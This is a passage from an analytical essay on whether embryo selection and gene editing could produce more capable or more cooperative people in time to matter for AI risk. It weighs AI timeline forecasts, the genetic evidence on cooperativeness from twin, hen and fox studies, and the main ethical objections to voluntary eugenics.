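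Nobody can make 500 edits in an embryo. The births of the first gene-edited babies became public in 2018. The Chinese scientist He Jiankui had created them by injecting editing tools shortly after fertilisation. *How to Make Superbabies* puts the practical limit of this method at about five edits, because the tools damage the cell and have only about a day to work. Each of the 500 edits would add a tenth of a point on average, so five would add half a point, or somewhat more if scientists chose the variants with the largest effects.

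Scientists would also need to know which variants to change. A polygenic score can use a variant that is only near the one affecting the trait, but editing the nearby variant would not change the trait. Finding the causal variants takes much more data than predicting the trait does.

The alternative is to edit stem cells and then turn one into an embryo. Stem cells can grow for weeks while technicians check each change and discard the failures. The author's hopes depend on a 2023 discovery by Sergiy Velychko and colleagues, who altered a protein used to make stem cells and obtained a type that may be able to form a whole organism. This method has the same problem with chemical marks as iterated selection.

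Gene editing is becoming more precise. *Report of gene-edited human embryos sparks worries about the technology's future uses* (Dattaro, 2026) describes how American scientists edited human embryos that they did not intend for pregnancy, using a more precise technique than He Jiankui had used. They edited the embryos at the single-cell stage, according to *Scientists Concerned Latest Gene Editing of Human Embryos Could "Open the Floodgates"* (Tangermann, 2026). This greater precision makes it more plausible that doctors will one day correct a single harmful gene. Raising intelligence, however, would take hundreds of changes, each with a tiny effect and its own small chance of doing harm.

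Even if the method worked in the laboratory, cautious doctors would want to watch a first group of children grow up before offering it widely, because some health problems might appear only at school age or later.

### Would the children grow up in time?

A child conceived now will turn 25 around 2052. If everyone began selecting embryos now, selected people would make up only about a tenth of the working-age population by then. A gain of 3.9 points per child would raise that population's average by about 0.4 points. At 3 percent uptake, the increase would be about 0.01 points.

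Some forecasters expect the decisive events in AI long before that, when a child conceived now would still be a baby. The *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published in November 2026 by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, reports that all its contributors think AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development substantially. It gives a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

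Other forecasters expect much slower progress. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would outperform professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming it happens this century, the median forecast was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, who have outstanding forecasting records. The child would be 22 or 23 in 2050 and 19 or 20 in 2047. Even these slower forecasts leave little time for the child's career to make a difference, although half of each group expected a later date.

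The panel answered in April and May, before much of the year's progress, and its milestone is broader than the one the AI Futures Project expects in 2027. AI could become dangerous well before it outperforms professionals in every office job, or remain under control long afterwards. But both forecasts make it doubtful that people who are embryos today will ever work on the problem.

Benson-Tilsen answers this objection in *New cause area* (2026) by noting that very gifted people start early. The mathematician John von Neumann was making important contributions by about 20, so the delay may be 15 to 20 years rather than 25. That would bring the date forward to the 2040s, which helps only if the slower forecasts are right.

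His main reply is that nobody should be very sure AGI will arrive soon, and he objects to putting the chance of it coming within 15 years above 80 percent. He agrees that if it is coming soon, the first priority is to pause or slow it. But a pause needs a safe way to end, and more capable people might provide one. Speeding up the technology now might make that possible in 40 years instead of 50. He estimates that this would reduce existential risk by about one percentage point, but admits that some assumptions behind such estimates are questionable.

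How much the hedge is worth depends mostly on one probability. Let *p* be the chance that nobody builds dangerous AI in the next 40 years, either because it proves difficult or because governments stop it. Suppose that in such a world the risk is then 1 percent a year until someone finds a way out, and that enhanced people have an even chance of finding one. Reaching that point ten years earlier avoids about half of a 10 percent risk, or five percentage points. Multiplied by *p*, the benefit is

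- 2.5 percentage points if *p* is 50 percent,
- 1 point if *p* is 20 percent,
- 0.25 points if *p* is 5 percent.

Benson-Tilsen's estimate thus fits someone who sees about a one-in-five chance of a long wait. A reader persuaded by the AI Futures Project would probably choose a much lower figure, unless they also expected a lasting pause. Reducing the risk by a quarter of a percentage point would still be a large benefit, if real, since everyone's survival is at stake. But putting the same money and talent into securing the pause, which would also protect people alive now, might reduce the risk more.

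A pause and amplification support each other in this calculation. Suppose AI has a 10 percent chance of developing slowly by itself and, if it does not, there is a 10 percent chance of a lasting pause. Then *p* is 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.10, or 19 percent. If campaigners doubled the chance of a pause, *p* would rise to 28 percent, which would increase the hedge's value by almost half.

The calculation assumes the large gains that Benson-Tilsen has in mind, which need technology that does not yet exist. Selection among five embryos is available today, but the four or five points it adds would not produce the researchers he wants. Iterated selection might produce them, but none can be born until laboratories solve the problem of the chemical marks. Progress in AI could speed up that research, but the children would still take just as long to grow up.

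In a comment on Benson-Tilsen's post, Riccardo Zucco proposed making AI safe first, then using it to develop enhancement quickly and carefully. This is attractive for anyone who wants enhancement for its own sake, but it gives up on using enhancement to make AI safe. Benson-Tilsen replied that he had spent about a decade on alignment research and that it is not remotely on track to succeed in time.

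Benson-Tilsen also argues that the prospect of more capable people would help before any of them grew up, by showing that nobody needs to gamble everything on AGI. This would work only if the public found that prospect convincing while the first children were still at school. Making living adults much more intelligent would avoid the wait, but he considers most methods of doing so unpromising, so he concentrates on reproduction.

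## Could people be selected for cooperativeness?

Muller came to rank cooperativeness above intelligence, but most of what geneticists know about embryo selection concerns intelligence and disease. Selecting embryos for cooperativeness would require inherited differences in the trait, a test that can detect them in an embryo, and parents who want to use the test. Animal breeders have made hens and foxes much less aggressive, but they controlled every mating.

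### The Genetic Virtue Project

The philosopher Mark Walker made the most direct modern proposal in *Enhancing genetic virtue* (2009). He wants philosophers, psychologists and geneticists to find the genetic correlates of virtuous behaviour and use biotechnology to promote them. In an earlier draft, *Genetic Virtue* (2003), he proposes that philosophers describe how a truthful, just or caring person behaves, psychologists measure how much people behave that way, and geneticists look for the variants involved. Parents could then choose or edit embryos accordingly.

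Walker argues that better upbringing alone is unlikely to eliminate cruelty and violence, because every known society has them, including rich and peaceful ones such as Canada. The historian Jamie Bronstein replied in *Objecting to the Genetic Virtue Program* that history does not justify so much pessimism about socialisation. Walker's response, *In defense of the Genetic Virtue Program*, states that he never denied that socialisation could bring further progress.

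Another weakness in his argument is that selection works only on differences between people. Parents cannot select against a fault that everyone shares, so the fact that violence occurs everywhere is poor evidence that selection could reduce it.

Walker's project depends on three empirical claims: virtues are stable traits, some are partly heritable, and scientists can find and control the genes responsible. To support the third, he cited 1990s studies linking a dopamine receptor gene to sensation-seeking. The political theorist Larry Arnhart pointed out in *Can Virtue be Genetically Engineered?* (2010) that later research had found only a small connection. *Personality Genomics*, a 2025 review by Schwaba, Nivard and colleagues, reports that most such single-gene findings have since turned out to be false positives. The biologist Athena Andreadis complained in *The tempting illusion of genetic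 virtue* that Walker lists the difficulties while implying that each is doubtful.

Arnhart accepts that people are born with different temperaments and that these affect how easily they acquire virtues. But he follows Aristotle in treating courage as a mean between cowardice and rashness, so a very fearless child may find courage as hard to learn as a very fearful one. Choosing the embryo with the highest score for fearlessness would miss that mean. He also asks who would set the standard. Walker praises Gandhi's pacifism, whereas some parents might want a child with the courage to be a soldier.

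### What twins do in trust games

Some of the most direct evidence on whether cooperativeness is inherited comes from twins who played the trust game, the money-sending game used in the oxytocin trials. Fraternal twins share about half as much of the genetic variation as identical twins do, so if identical twins behave more alike, genes probably explain part of the difference between people.

David Cesarini and colleagues published a study in 2008 that ran this test in Sweden and the United States. They estimated the heritability of trust at 20 percent in Sweden and 10 percent in the United States, with wide uncertainty ranges of 3 to 38 percent and 4 to 21 percent, according to *Oxytocin and Vasopressin Receptor Gene Polymorphisms*. The amounts that identical twins sent had a correlation of only 0.25 in Sweden and 0.13 in the United States. Because these twins shared both their genes and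 a childhood home, genes and home together explained at most about a quarter of the variation in Sweden and an eighth in the United States.

Questionnaire studies have produced conflicting estimates of how heritable trust is. *Genetic Influences Are Virtually Absent for Trust* (Van Lange, Vinkhuyzen and Posthuma, 2014) reports almost no genetic effect. *Exploring the Genetic Etiology of Trust in Adolescents* (Wootton, Davis and colleagues, 2016) puts the heritability of general trust at 57 percent among more than 7,000 British twins. Questionnaires measure how trusting people usually feel, while one round of a game records a single decision that might have been different the next day. Neither shows how the same person would treat a rival when the stakes are high.

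Even a reliable heritability figure of 20 percent would not help anyone choose an embryo, because twin studies estimate how much of the variation is genetic without identifying the variants involved. To build a polygenic score, researchers would need DNA and trust-game results from probably hundreds of thousands of people. The score would still miss any effects of rare variants or combinations of genes.

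### Predicting personality from DNA

Researchers do have samples of that size for agreeableness, which includes trust. *A genome-wide investigation into the underlying genetic architecture of personality traits* combined data on at least 237,000 people for each trait and reported the first three locations in the genome reliably linked to agreeableness. A larger study followed in *Nature* in September 2026, with data on agreeableness from about 600,000 people. It linked more than 1,200 genes to the five main personality traits, according to Live Science's *1 million people's genes reveal the heritability of the Big Five*.

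Finding more variants did not make personality much more predictable, because each has a tiny effect. Twin studies attribute 30 to 60 percent of the variation in personality to genes, but Schwaba and colleagues report that common variants account for only 5 to 15 percent, with a median of about 10. The 2026 study confirmed this range. Rare variants may explain part of the gap. The twin estimates may also be too high, because twins may rate themselves as similar for reasons unrelated to their genes, as Michel Nivard, who worked on the study, told Live Science.

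Schwaba and colleagues also found that differences in genetic scores predicted personality about as well between siblings as between unrelated people. The scores therefore owe little to family background, and they would keep most of their predictive power when used to choose among a couple's embryos.

If a genetic score explained 10 percent of the variation in agreeableness, choosing the highest-scoring of five embryos would raise the trait by about a quarter of a standard deviation. Ten percent is close to the most that common genetic variants could explain, and today's scores explain less. If agreeableness affected cooperation as much as trust did at Purdue, by about two percentage points per standard deviation, this selection would raise cooperation by about half a percentage point.

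Scores for antisocial behaviour are somewhat more useful. One, built from data on 1.5 million people, predicts "externalising", a tendency towards impulsive and rule-breaking behaviour. Tanksley and colleagues (2024), in *Do polygenic indices capture direct effects on child externalizing behavior problems*, report that it explained 9 to 10 percent of the variation in a combined measure of externalising in adults. But part of that comes from family circumstances. When Tanksley's team used methods that remove those influences, a score one standard deviation higher was associated with 0.13 to 0.19 standard deviations more problem behaviour in British children. Squaring these figures shows that the score explained 1.7 to 3.6 percent of the variation. Scores for childhood aggression have done worse, explaining less than half a percent among Dutch seven-year-olds.

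A small change in the average can matter at the extreme. If every family chose the embryo with the lowest externalising score out of five, average problem behaviour would fall by 0.11 to 0.16 standard deviations. If problem behaviour follows a bell curve, the number of children more than two standard deviations above the present average would fall by roughly a quarter to a third. This could be a worthwhile social benefit, but if 3 percent of families did this, the reduction would be 1 percent at most. Externalising, like the impulsive violence in the sertraline trial, is also a poor guide to who might plan a biological attack.

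### Hens and foxes

William Muir, an animal geneticist at Purdue University, started a breeding experiment in 1982 to reduce deaths among hens with untrimmed beaks in crowded cages. Such hens often peck one another to death. Breeders usually choose the hens that lay the most eggs, but a hen may lay well partly because she bullies her cage-mates. Muir instead housed hens with the same father together and chose or rejected each family as a group for breeding, based on how long its members survived and how many eggs they laid.

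In Muir's 1996 report, annual mortality fell from 68 percent in the second generation to 8.8 percent in the fourth. Annual egg production rose from 91 to 237 eggs per hen housed, mostly because the hens lived about twice as long. The unselected hens lived alone, so the fall in mortality in the group cages may partly reflect conditions that changed from year to year.

Muir and James Craig later compared hens from different lines in cages of twelve. About 20 percent of the selected hens died, compared with 54 percent of unselected hens and 89 percent of a commercial strain. The commercial figure looks worse than it is because farmers usually trimmed those birds' beaks. But the difference between the selected and unselected hens is strong evidence that the breeding worked.

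Selecting whole groups can succeed where selecting individuals fails. Suppose a peaceful hen in a cage of nine lays 200 eggs, while a bully lays 20 more but reduces the output of each of her eight cage-mates by 10. Selecting the best individual layers would favour the bully, even though she lowers the cage's total by 60 eggs. Selecting the most productive cages would take that loss into account.

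| Cage | Eggs per peaceful hen | Eggs per bully | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine peaceful hens | 200 | – | 1,800 |
| Eight peaceful hens and one bully | 190 | 220 | 1,740 |
| Nine bullies | – | 140 | 1,260 |

A breeder who picks the best layer in the mixed cage picks the bully. If the breeder keeps doing this, the cages fill with bullies and each hen lays only 140 eggs. A breeder who compares the total number of eggs from each cage picks the peaceful cage, because the total reflects the harm that hens do to one another.

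In 2007 Piter Bijma, Muir and colleagues measured how a hen's genes affect her cage-mates' survival in another flock with high mortality from pecking. These effects, which standard methods overlook, accounted for two-thirds of the heritable variation in survival. Housing relatives together also helped Muir, because cages of unrelated birds would have had similar mixtures of genes, leaving fewer differences between cages for him to select on.

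The Russian fox experiment, which Dmitry Belyaev began in Siberia in 1959 with foxes from fur farms, selected individual foxes for tameness. Lyudmila Trut continued it after his death. Researchers offered each pup food while trying to stroke it, and graded its reaction. They usually let no more than 5 percent of males and about 20 percent of females breed. By the tenth generation, 18 percent of pups were in the tamest class, meaning they whimpered for attention and licked people as dogs do. Trut reported in 1999 that the figure had reached 70 to 80 percent.

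Tame foxes also tended to have patchy coats, floppy ears and curled tails, which many scientists took as evidence that selection for tameness brings other changes with it. Kathryn Lord and colleagues challenged this in *The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome*. They traced the founding foxes to farms in eastern Canada, where breeders had already produced friendly foxes and some with spotted coats decades earlier, so Belyaev did not start with wild animals. Their criticism weakens the claim about side effects but does not overturn the finding that selection made the foxes tamer. However, tameness towards people is different from cooperation with other foxes, which nobody selected for.

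Both experiments depended on controlled mating, short generations and a result that was easy to measure. Muir could reject a whole family of hens if its members killed one another. Hens begin laying at about five months, and foxes can breed before they are a year old. The foxes had gone through 30 to 35 generations by 1999, which would take people about 900 years. Embryo selection avoids controlled mating, and iterated embryo selection might avoid the long wait between generations, but neither provides a measure of human cooperativeness as simple as counting eggs.

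### Measuring cooperativeness in people

People cooperate more with some partners than with others. *Trust learning in the repeated trust game* explains that people start with a general level of trust, then rely instead on evidence about the particular partner. Hiraishi, Shikishima and colleagues (2015), in *Heritability of decisions and outcomes of public goods games*, asked Japanese twins how much they would contribute to a group fund. The heritability of their decisions was fairly small overall but greater when they knew that others had contributed generously. Genes may therefore matter more once cooperation is under way than when distrustful rivals have to begin it, which would make selecting for cooperativeness less useful for arms control.

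Nearly all the large genetic studies of personality use questionnaires, and people can give flattering answers. Walker recognises this problem but expects psychologists to find ways around it. It may not be serious in anonymous research, where people gain little by lying. Schwaba and colleagues note that ratings by friends and family tend to give similar results. Faking would be a much greater problem if a sperm bank used questionnaires to choose donors.

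Agreeableness also seems to mean different things to different groups. When Schwaba and colleagues compared genetic associations across regions, questionnaires, age groups and other categories, the average correlation was 0.72 for agreeableness and 0.90 for the other four traits. Their hypothetical example is that Americans might regard sarcasm as more disagreeable than the British do. A genetic variant that made people sarcastic would then lower agreeableness scores more in the United States than in Britain.

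A trait can also differ from the virtue it is supposed to represent. Walker discusses Stanley Milgram's experiments, in which 26 of 40 volunteers obeyed instructions to give another person what they believed were 450-volt shocks. Some psychologists take this as evidence that behaviour depends more on situation than on character. Walker replies that obedience may itself be a stable trait. This defends his first claim but creates a problem for his project, since an obedient person can look cooperative. Laurent Bègue and colleagues reported in 2015 that more agreeable people gave stronger shocks in a French version of the experiment, staged as a television game show. The study was small, but it is a reason to doubt that selecting for agreeableness would produce people who refuse orders to do harm.

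Loyalty is similarly ambiguous. Muir's hens could not attack other cages, so a group could improve its score only by living peacefully and laying well. Human groups can also gain by defeating their rivals. Jung-Kyoo Choi and Samuel Bowles simulated the evolution of such groups in 2007 and found that generosity towards insiders and hostility towards outsiders tended to spread together. Selecting people for the success of their company or nation might strengthen both traits.

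### What parents would choose

Even if scientists overcame these problems and could identify which embryo would become the most cooperative adult, parents might not want to choose it. Anomaly illustrates why with a game for 50 players, each of whom starts with $10. The organiser doubles whatever they put into a common fund and divides it equally among all 50. If everyone contributes everything, each player ends up with $20, but a player who keeps the $10 while the other 49 contribute theirs ends up with $29.60.

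Each $10 contribution returns only 40 cents to the person who made it. Parents who wanted their child to finish with the most money would therefore choose a child who keeps the $10, whatever other parents did. If all parents did this, every child would finish with $10 instead of $20. Procreative beneficence, the principle that parents should seek the best life for their own child, could thus leave all the children worse off.

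Earnings data provide some evidence of this conflict. Timothy Judge, Beth Livingston and Charlice Hurst found in 2012 that American men low in agreeableness earned about 18 percent more than men high in it. The difference was smaller among women. Disagreeable men may earn more because they bargain harder or because they choose better-paid jobs. Either way, parents ambitious for their children might hesitate to select for agreeableness if they saw these figures.

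Many parents want kind children for reasons other than money, and kindness can also benefit the child. In experiments where players can see who contributed, many will give up some of their own money to punish those who did not. Anomaly calls people "strong reciprocators" if they readily start cooperating and punish cheats at their own expense. His "weak reciprocators" cooperate when others do but cheat when they expect to escape detection. A child inclined to break agreements would do badly in a society that easily caught cheats, but might prosper at other people's expense in a trusting society with little monitoring.

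Parents' incentives therefore depend on how well their society detects cheating. Better monitoring would give parents more reason to choose cooperative children, but it would also make people cooperate more without any genetic change. Where cheating is hard to detect, selection for cooperativeness might do the most good, but parents would have the weakest selfish reason to choose it. A reader of Arnhart's essay saw a similar problem between countries, arguing that the last nation to breed a peaceful population would have an advantage over the others.

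Anomaly suggests that small political communities might help if they could exclude people who ignored the social consequences of their reproductive choices. Communities with good norms would prosper and others might copy those norms, a process he compares to group selection. Some of the benefit of having cooperative children would then return to the community that raised them. But people move and marry across borders, so the groups would not stay as separate as Muir's cages, and a community might wait 30 years to find out whether its choices had worked. It could also prosper for other reasons, such as oil or a good harbour, and its neighbours might copy norms that had not contributed to its success.

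## What are the ethical objections, and do they apply to voluntary selection?

Some ethical objections to eugenics apply only when people are forced. Others apply to social pressure. If a community shuns people for their reproductive choices, a couple who depend on their neighbours may feel unable to refuse selection even though no one forces them. A few objections apply even to a couple who choose an embryo in complete privacy.

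### Rights over one's own body

Sterilising a woman against her will violates her right to control her own body and her right to decide whether to have children, even if the genetic diagnosis is correct. Compulsory embryo selection would violate both rights too, because the state would have to force women through IVF or forbid pregnancies that began in any other way. In IVF, a woman usually takes hormones for about ten days before a doctor collects her eggs with a needle.

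Compulsory sterilisation differs from quarantine, which defenders of compulsion can cite to show that rights have limits, much as Holmes cited vaccination. Quarantine restrains someone who could infect others tomorrow, and it ends when they recover. Sterilisation is usually permanent, and a woman who might one day have a child with a low test score doesn't threaten anyone in that way.

Incentives are harder to judge. If a state pays couples to use embryo selection, those who decline are no worse off than before. But if it cuts the benefits of couples who decline, it is in effect fining them, and the objection applies.

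Reproductive rights count in favour of private selection, since anyone who wants to ban it has to explain why the state should stop couples from acting on information about their own embryos, as some governments do. British rules, for example, forbid selecting embryos for traits such as intelligence. Ball (2026), in *There is a word for this, and that word is ‘eugenics’*, finds it unclear whether those rules would stop parents who had the screening done abroad and then insisted on a particular embryo. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most defenders of liberal eugenics accept some limits on parents, for example to prevent choices that are clearly against a child's interests. Most also deny that couples have a duty to use IVF, because it is expensive, often fails and is especially demanding for women.

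### Does selection harm the child?

The philosopher Derek Parfit illustrated the non-identity problem with a 14-year-old girl who decides to have a baby. She is too young to give it a good start in life. If she waited ten years, she could give a child a much better start, but it would be a different child, from a different egg and sperm. As long as the first child has a life worth living, it is hard to say that her decision harmed him, because otherwise he would never have existed.

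The non-identity problem applies directly to embryo selection. Suppose a couple have two embryos, one of which would become a deaf child. If they implant that one, the child cannot complain that he would have been better off had they chosen the other, because he would not have existed. If they implant the other because of its high score for intelligence, that child cannot say that being selected made her worse off, even if she hates the reason for it. Parents who refuse to select can therefore use the same defence as parents who select.

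Embryo selection doesn't improve the chosen child's genes, since she would have had exactly the same ones if the doctor had picked her embryo at random. This undermines advocates' popular argument that selection gives a child a better start. Gene editing is different because it normally changes an embryo that the parents would have implanted anyway, so a good edit can benefit the resulting person and a bad one can harm them.

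Many people still think that parents can have a duty to select. Sparrow (2011), in *A Not-So-New Eugenics*, compares parents who fail to remove an environmental hazard with parents who fail to select against a genetic disorder that has the same effect. Both couples could have avoided having a child with a serious disability, but only the first couple's child could have been born healthy. Anyone who thinks the second couple also did wrong needs an impersonal reason, meaning a reason to bring about a better outcome even if it is better for nobody in particular. Allen Buchanan, Dan Brock, Norman Daniels and Daniel Wikler accept an impersonal principle in *From Chance to Choice* (2000), but only for preventing serious suffering or severely restricted opportunity, and only where parents can do so without a substantial burden.

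The non-identity problem concerns only the choice of embryo. Parents who select for intelligence and then belittle a child of average ability still harm that child. Defenders of sterilisation cannot appeal to the problem either, because the woman being sterilised already exists.

### The duty to have the best child

Julian Savulescu's principle of procreative beneficence goes much further than preventing serious disease. It covers intelligence, temperament and anything else that affects how well a child's life is likely to go. In *The moral obligation to create children with the best chance*, Savulescu and Kahane (2009) describe this as a "significant moral reason". They have also compared its force to that of the advice to give one's child the best education, which other considerations can outweigh. In *Understanding procreative beneficence*, they say the two best objections are that the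 principle needs an account of human well-being and that it relies on impersonal reasons.

Another objection is that the principle confuses having a reason with having an obligation. Sparrow argues in *Procreative Beneficence, Obligation, and Eugenics* (2007) that parents may have some reason to want the best possible child without any obligation to produce one. Even excellent parents do not do everything they believe would be best for their children.

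In his 2011 paper, Sparrow asks what would follow if the duty existed. In any given environment, one genome will nearly always offer better prospects than another, so parents in the same society should all aim for the same sort of child. The duty might even require them to use a stranger's spare embryo if it had better prospects than any of their own. Prospects also depend on other people's prejudices. Where racism, sexism and homophobia are common, a white heterosexual boy can expect an easier life, so parents who want the best life for their child have a reason to choose much the same kind of child as the old eugenicists wanted.

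Savulescu answers that people should fight injustice by changing society instead of their children's genes. Sparrow thinks this answer could undermine Savulescu's own position. Advocates of the new eugenics say they care about individual well-being, and a dark-skinned child in a racist society may have a harder life. If advocates say parents should choose that child anyway for the sake of a social goal, they are putting society before the individual, as the old eugenicists did.

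Savulescu and John Harris, who also defends a duty to enhance, both leave the final decision to parents. Sparrow doubts that their reasoning allows this. If enhanced children do as much good as they claim, he argues, governments should run "better babies" campaigns, citizens should revive the eugenics societies, and some mild coercion may be justified. States already fine and even imprison polluters to protect future generations, although environmental policy also affects who will be born. Savulescu and Kahane deny that their principle has to rest on consequentialism, the view that only outcomes matter morally, but Sparrow is not convinced.

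Sparrow is right that a duty to produce the best outcome is hard to limit. In practice, though, parents are less likely to converge on a single type of child, because they choose among a handful of their own embryos using imprecise scores, and no embryo is best in every respect. Pressure on parents is a more realistic worry, and it could arise even if nobody accepted Savulescu's principle. Sparrow expects this pressure to come more from the market than from the state, until parents have to use the technology so that their children can compete. Fechtel (2026), in *Is Your Embryo Harvard Material?*, describes large advertisements that Nucleus Genomics put up in the New York subway in 2025, urging parents to "Have a smarter baby". Parents can ignore an advertisement, but screening becomes harder to refuse once their friends start to see not screening as neglect.

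### What selection implies about living people

Sterilisation laws classed some citizens as unfit to have children, which denied them equal respect whatever the genetic results. Incentives can also deny people equal respect, even without force. In *Genomic emancipation contra eugenics*, Benson-Tilsen imagines a government that pays only light-skinned people to have children. The policy compels nobody and stops nobody from reproducing, but he regards it as both wrong and eugenic.

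It is less clear that private selection ranks people. In 2015 UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee warned that editing embryos for enhancement would endanger the equal dignity of all human beings. Gurcan (2024) questions this argument in *Moral equality and reprogenetic autonomy in the genomic era*. People can value a trait without thinking that those who have it matter more. Most parents hope for a clever child, but hardly any of them think clever people should have more votes than others. Benson-Tilsen compares traits to equipment rather than treating them as part of who a person is. The comparison works well for resistance to malaria, but less well for intelligence or kindness, which many people consider part of who they are.

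Disability scholars have developed the objection furthest. The bioethicist Adrienne Asch, who was blind, argued that prenatal selection lets one trait stand for a whole person, as when a couple who want a child learn a single fact about this one and stop wanting it. The expressivist objection is that such choices express contempt for living people with the same condition.

Buchanan and his colleagues reply that people can want to prevent a disability without devaluing anyone who has it. Parents who vaccinate a child against polio do not insult polio survivors. Asch could answer that the vaccine protects a child the parents will raise either way, whereas selection replaces one possible child with another. But this difference makes selection contemptuous only if discarding an embryo is like rejecting a person. Parents may also have other motives, such as doubt that they could afford the care.

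Selection can affect disabled people even if it implies no judgement of them. Veit and colleagues support preventing type 1 diabetes, although one of them has it and would be affected if there were no new cases. He would have fewer people to share the experience with, and companies would have less reason to improve the treatments. A vaccine against diabetes would cause the same losses, so they are a better argument for continuing to fund treatment than for banning selection.

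Outsiders may also misjudge what a disability is like. Gary Albrecht and Patrick Devlieger reported in 1999 that 54 percent of the people with serious disabilities they interviewed rated their quality of life as good or excellent. Savulescu and Kahane partly allow for this by redefining a disability as a lasting trait that lowers a person's well-being in particular circumstances. In parts of Martha's Vineyard, an island off Massachusetts, hereditary deafness was once so common that hearing people used sign language too. Under this definition, deafness would have been much less of a disability there, and possibly not one at all. Savulescu also defends the right of parents to choose a child with a disability, even though he may think the choice is mistaken.

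The expressivist objection is strongest when a government makes the choice. Benson-Tilsen would accept vouchers that all parents could spend at a clinic as they wished, but not vouchers for having children without autism, which would put the state's authority behind a judgement about autistic people. Arguments from existential risk raise a similar problem. If advocates tell the public that humanity may die out because people are not intelligent enough, someone with an intellectual disability could reasonably conclude that the advocates see people like her as part of the danger. A couple who select an embryo for private reasons are not telling her this.

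### The child's freedom

In *The Future of Human Nature* (2003), the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas worried that a person who learns her parents chose her genes for a purpose might no longer see herself as the sole author of her life. She can't argue with that choice and eventually reject it, as children can with their upbringing. Habermas also thought that the relation between a designer and the person they design was permanently unequal, which would undermine a society of free equals. He made an exception for preventing severe disease, because parents can safely presume that the child would consent.

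Agar (2012) begins his defence of liberal eugenics by comparing genetic choices to upbringing. *Eugenesia liberal*, a Spanish translation of his 1998 essay, argues that traits come from genes and environment acting together, so deliberate changes to either deserve similar scrutiny. Parents are already allowed to hire tutors and control a child's diet to try to make her more intelligent. Much of this is as hard to undo as a genetic choice, since an adult cannot change which language she learned first or whether she grew up playing the violin.

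Benson-Tilsen points out that leaving genes to nature can also harm a child who never consented to it. He proposes asking children born from selected embryos, once they are old enough, what they think of their parents' choices, so that later parents can learn from the answers. The idea is sensible, but it would take years, and some of those children may hesitate to criticise a choice without which they would not exist.

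Habermas's objection applies better to editing hundreds of genes than to today's embryo selection. A child chosen from five embryos has a genome that her parents could easily have produced by chance, and an expected advantage of a few IQ points does not determine her career. However, her parents may believe they have bought a much larger advantage. Doron Blake felt burdened by other people's expectations even though nobody had edited his genes.

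Michael Sandel objects to the attitude of the parents. In *The Case Against Perfection* (2007), he argues that parents should treat children as gifts and remain open to what they cannot control, though he does not object to healing the sick. According to *The Hubris of Genetic Enhancement*, the New York Sun's review of the book, he makes a related point about sport, where people admire natural gifts as well as effort. Sandel accepts that genetic selection resembles intensive tutoring, but he draws the opposite conclusion from Agar, arguing that ambitious parents already do too much of both.

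This may describe some parents well, but a mother who pays for a maths tutor can still adore a son who fails the exam, and a mother who selects an embryo can love her child just as unconditionally. Sandel's argument is also a weak basis for a ban, since governments do not usually prohibit bad attitudes. Unlike most objections to eugenics, it applies more to free choice than to compulsion. Parents who select only because the law requires it show no desire for mastery, although their government does.

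Agar does want to limit what parents may choose. The geneticist James Watson said that if a gene for sexuality were found, a woman should be free to avoid having a gay child. Agar thinks liberals need a reason to restrict some choices, and finds it in respect for the future person's own plans for life. *Liberalism and Eugenics* summarises the principle as allowing parents to make only changes that will benefit the child whatever way of life the child adopts. This resembles the philosopher Joel Feinberg's idea that a child has a right to an open future. Agar's principle would probably allow parents to improve a child's memory, but not to give the child a body suited only to basketball. The principle needs rewording for embryo selection, because choosing an embryo does not benefit the child who comes from it. Parents could instead select for traits that are useful in almost any life.

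Agar also gives an example that bears on cooperation. Very individualistic parents, misled by a caricature of evolution, might choose fiercely competitive children. Those children would find it hard to get what they wanted in a world full of people like themselves.

### Unequal access

Rich families will be the first to benefit from any expensive technology that works. Ball reports that Gaia Ghirardi, Arno Van Hootegem and Paige Harden argued in *Nature Human Behaviour* in September 2026 that polygenic embryo testing will "widen reproductive inequalities" whether or not it delivers what customers want. Even a useless test could do this if parents who could not afford it came to feel, or heard from others, that they had failed their children.

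The advantage would be small at first. Judging by how earnings vary with IQ within a country, a four-point gain is worth about 4 percent in pay. But children would inherit part of the IQ gain. If people selected as embryos tended to marry one another and selected their own embryos, the gains could add up over several generations.

*From Chance to Choice* treats access to genetic treatment as a question of justice. Societies used to regard natural inequalities as bad luck that nobody could redistribute. Once doctors can prevent a genetic disease, Buchanan and his colleagues argue, the state may owe that help to future people, because disease reduces their opportunities. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of Agar's *Liberal Eugenics* notes that on this view the state may have to provide gene therapy and parents may have to use it. Such duties are hard to reconcile with free choice,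 so Agar seems to accept them only within strict limits.

Subsidies would not help with traits such as height, where the advantage comes from having more than other people. Benson-Tilsen asks parents not to seek these advantages. A reader who commented on *Genomic emancipation contra eugenics* replied that Benson-Tilsen's commitments rule out every plausible way to stop parents from competing for them, except moral appeals, which have rarely worked. Benson-Tilsen conceded "a significant tension" between leaving decisions to individuals and preventing choices that are bad for everyone. Disease resistance does not have this problem, because one child's immunity is no less valuable when other children have it too.

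Enhancement could exclude some people even if it were widespread and did everyone some good. Buchanan and his colleagues compare society to a group choosing a card game. If the group chooses bridge, small children cannot join in, though they could have played something simpler. Similarly, illiteracy was no great handicap in a medieval village where hardly anyone could read, but it is a severe one where people need to read forms and road signs. If most people became much more intelligent, they might redesign work and public life to suit themselves. People with ordinary abilities would then become disabled without having changed, and could be shut out of cooperation even if the enhancement was meant to improve it.

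The objection about unequal access is strongest when parents have to buy selection themselves, and it would largely not apply to a compulsory programme that covered every family. Neutral vouchers would make access more equal, though couples would still need the time for IVF and a willingness to go through it.

### Who decides which traits are good?

In state programmes, officials choose the traits, and the results became notorious in the twentieth century. Liberal eugenics lets parents choose instead, but they need some guidance, and the obvious guidelines involve judgements about how people ought to live. Even the guideline "avoid disease" depends on such judgements. Agar cites the philosopher Philip Kitcher, who points out that people once regarded homosexuality and left-handedness as diseases.

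Companies also influence the choice by deciding which traits to score, and some combine many predictions into a single health index. Benson-Tilsen warns that whoever designs such an index in effect makes part of the parents' decision, so he wants clinics to let parents consider each trait separately. Ghirardi and her colleagues say that leaving embryo testing to the market "is not a neutral policy choice".

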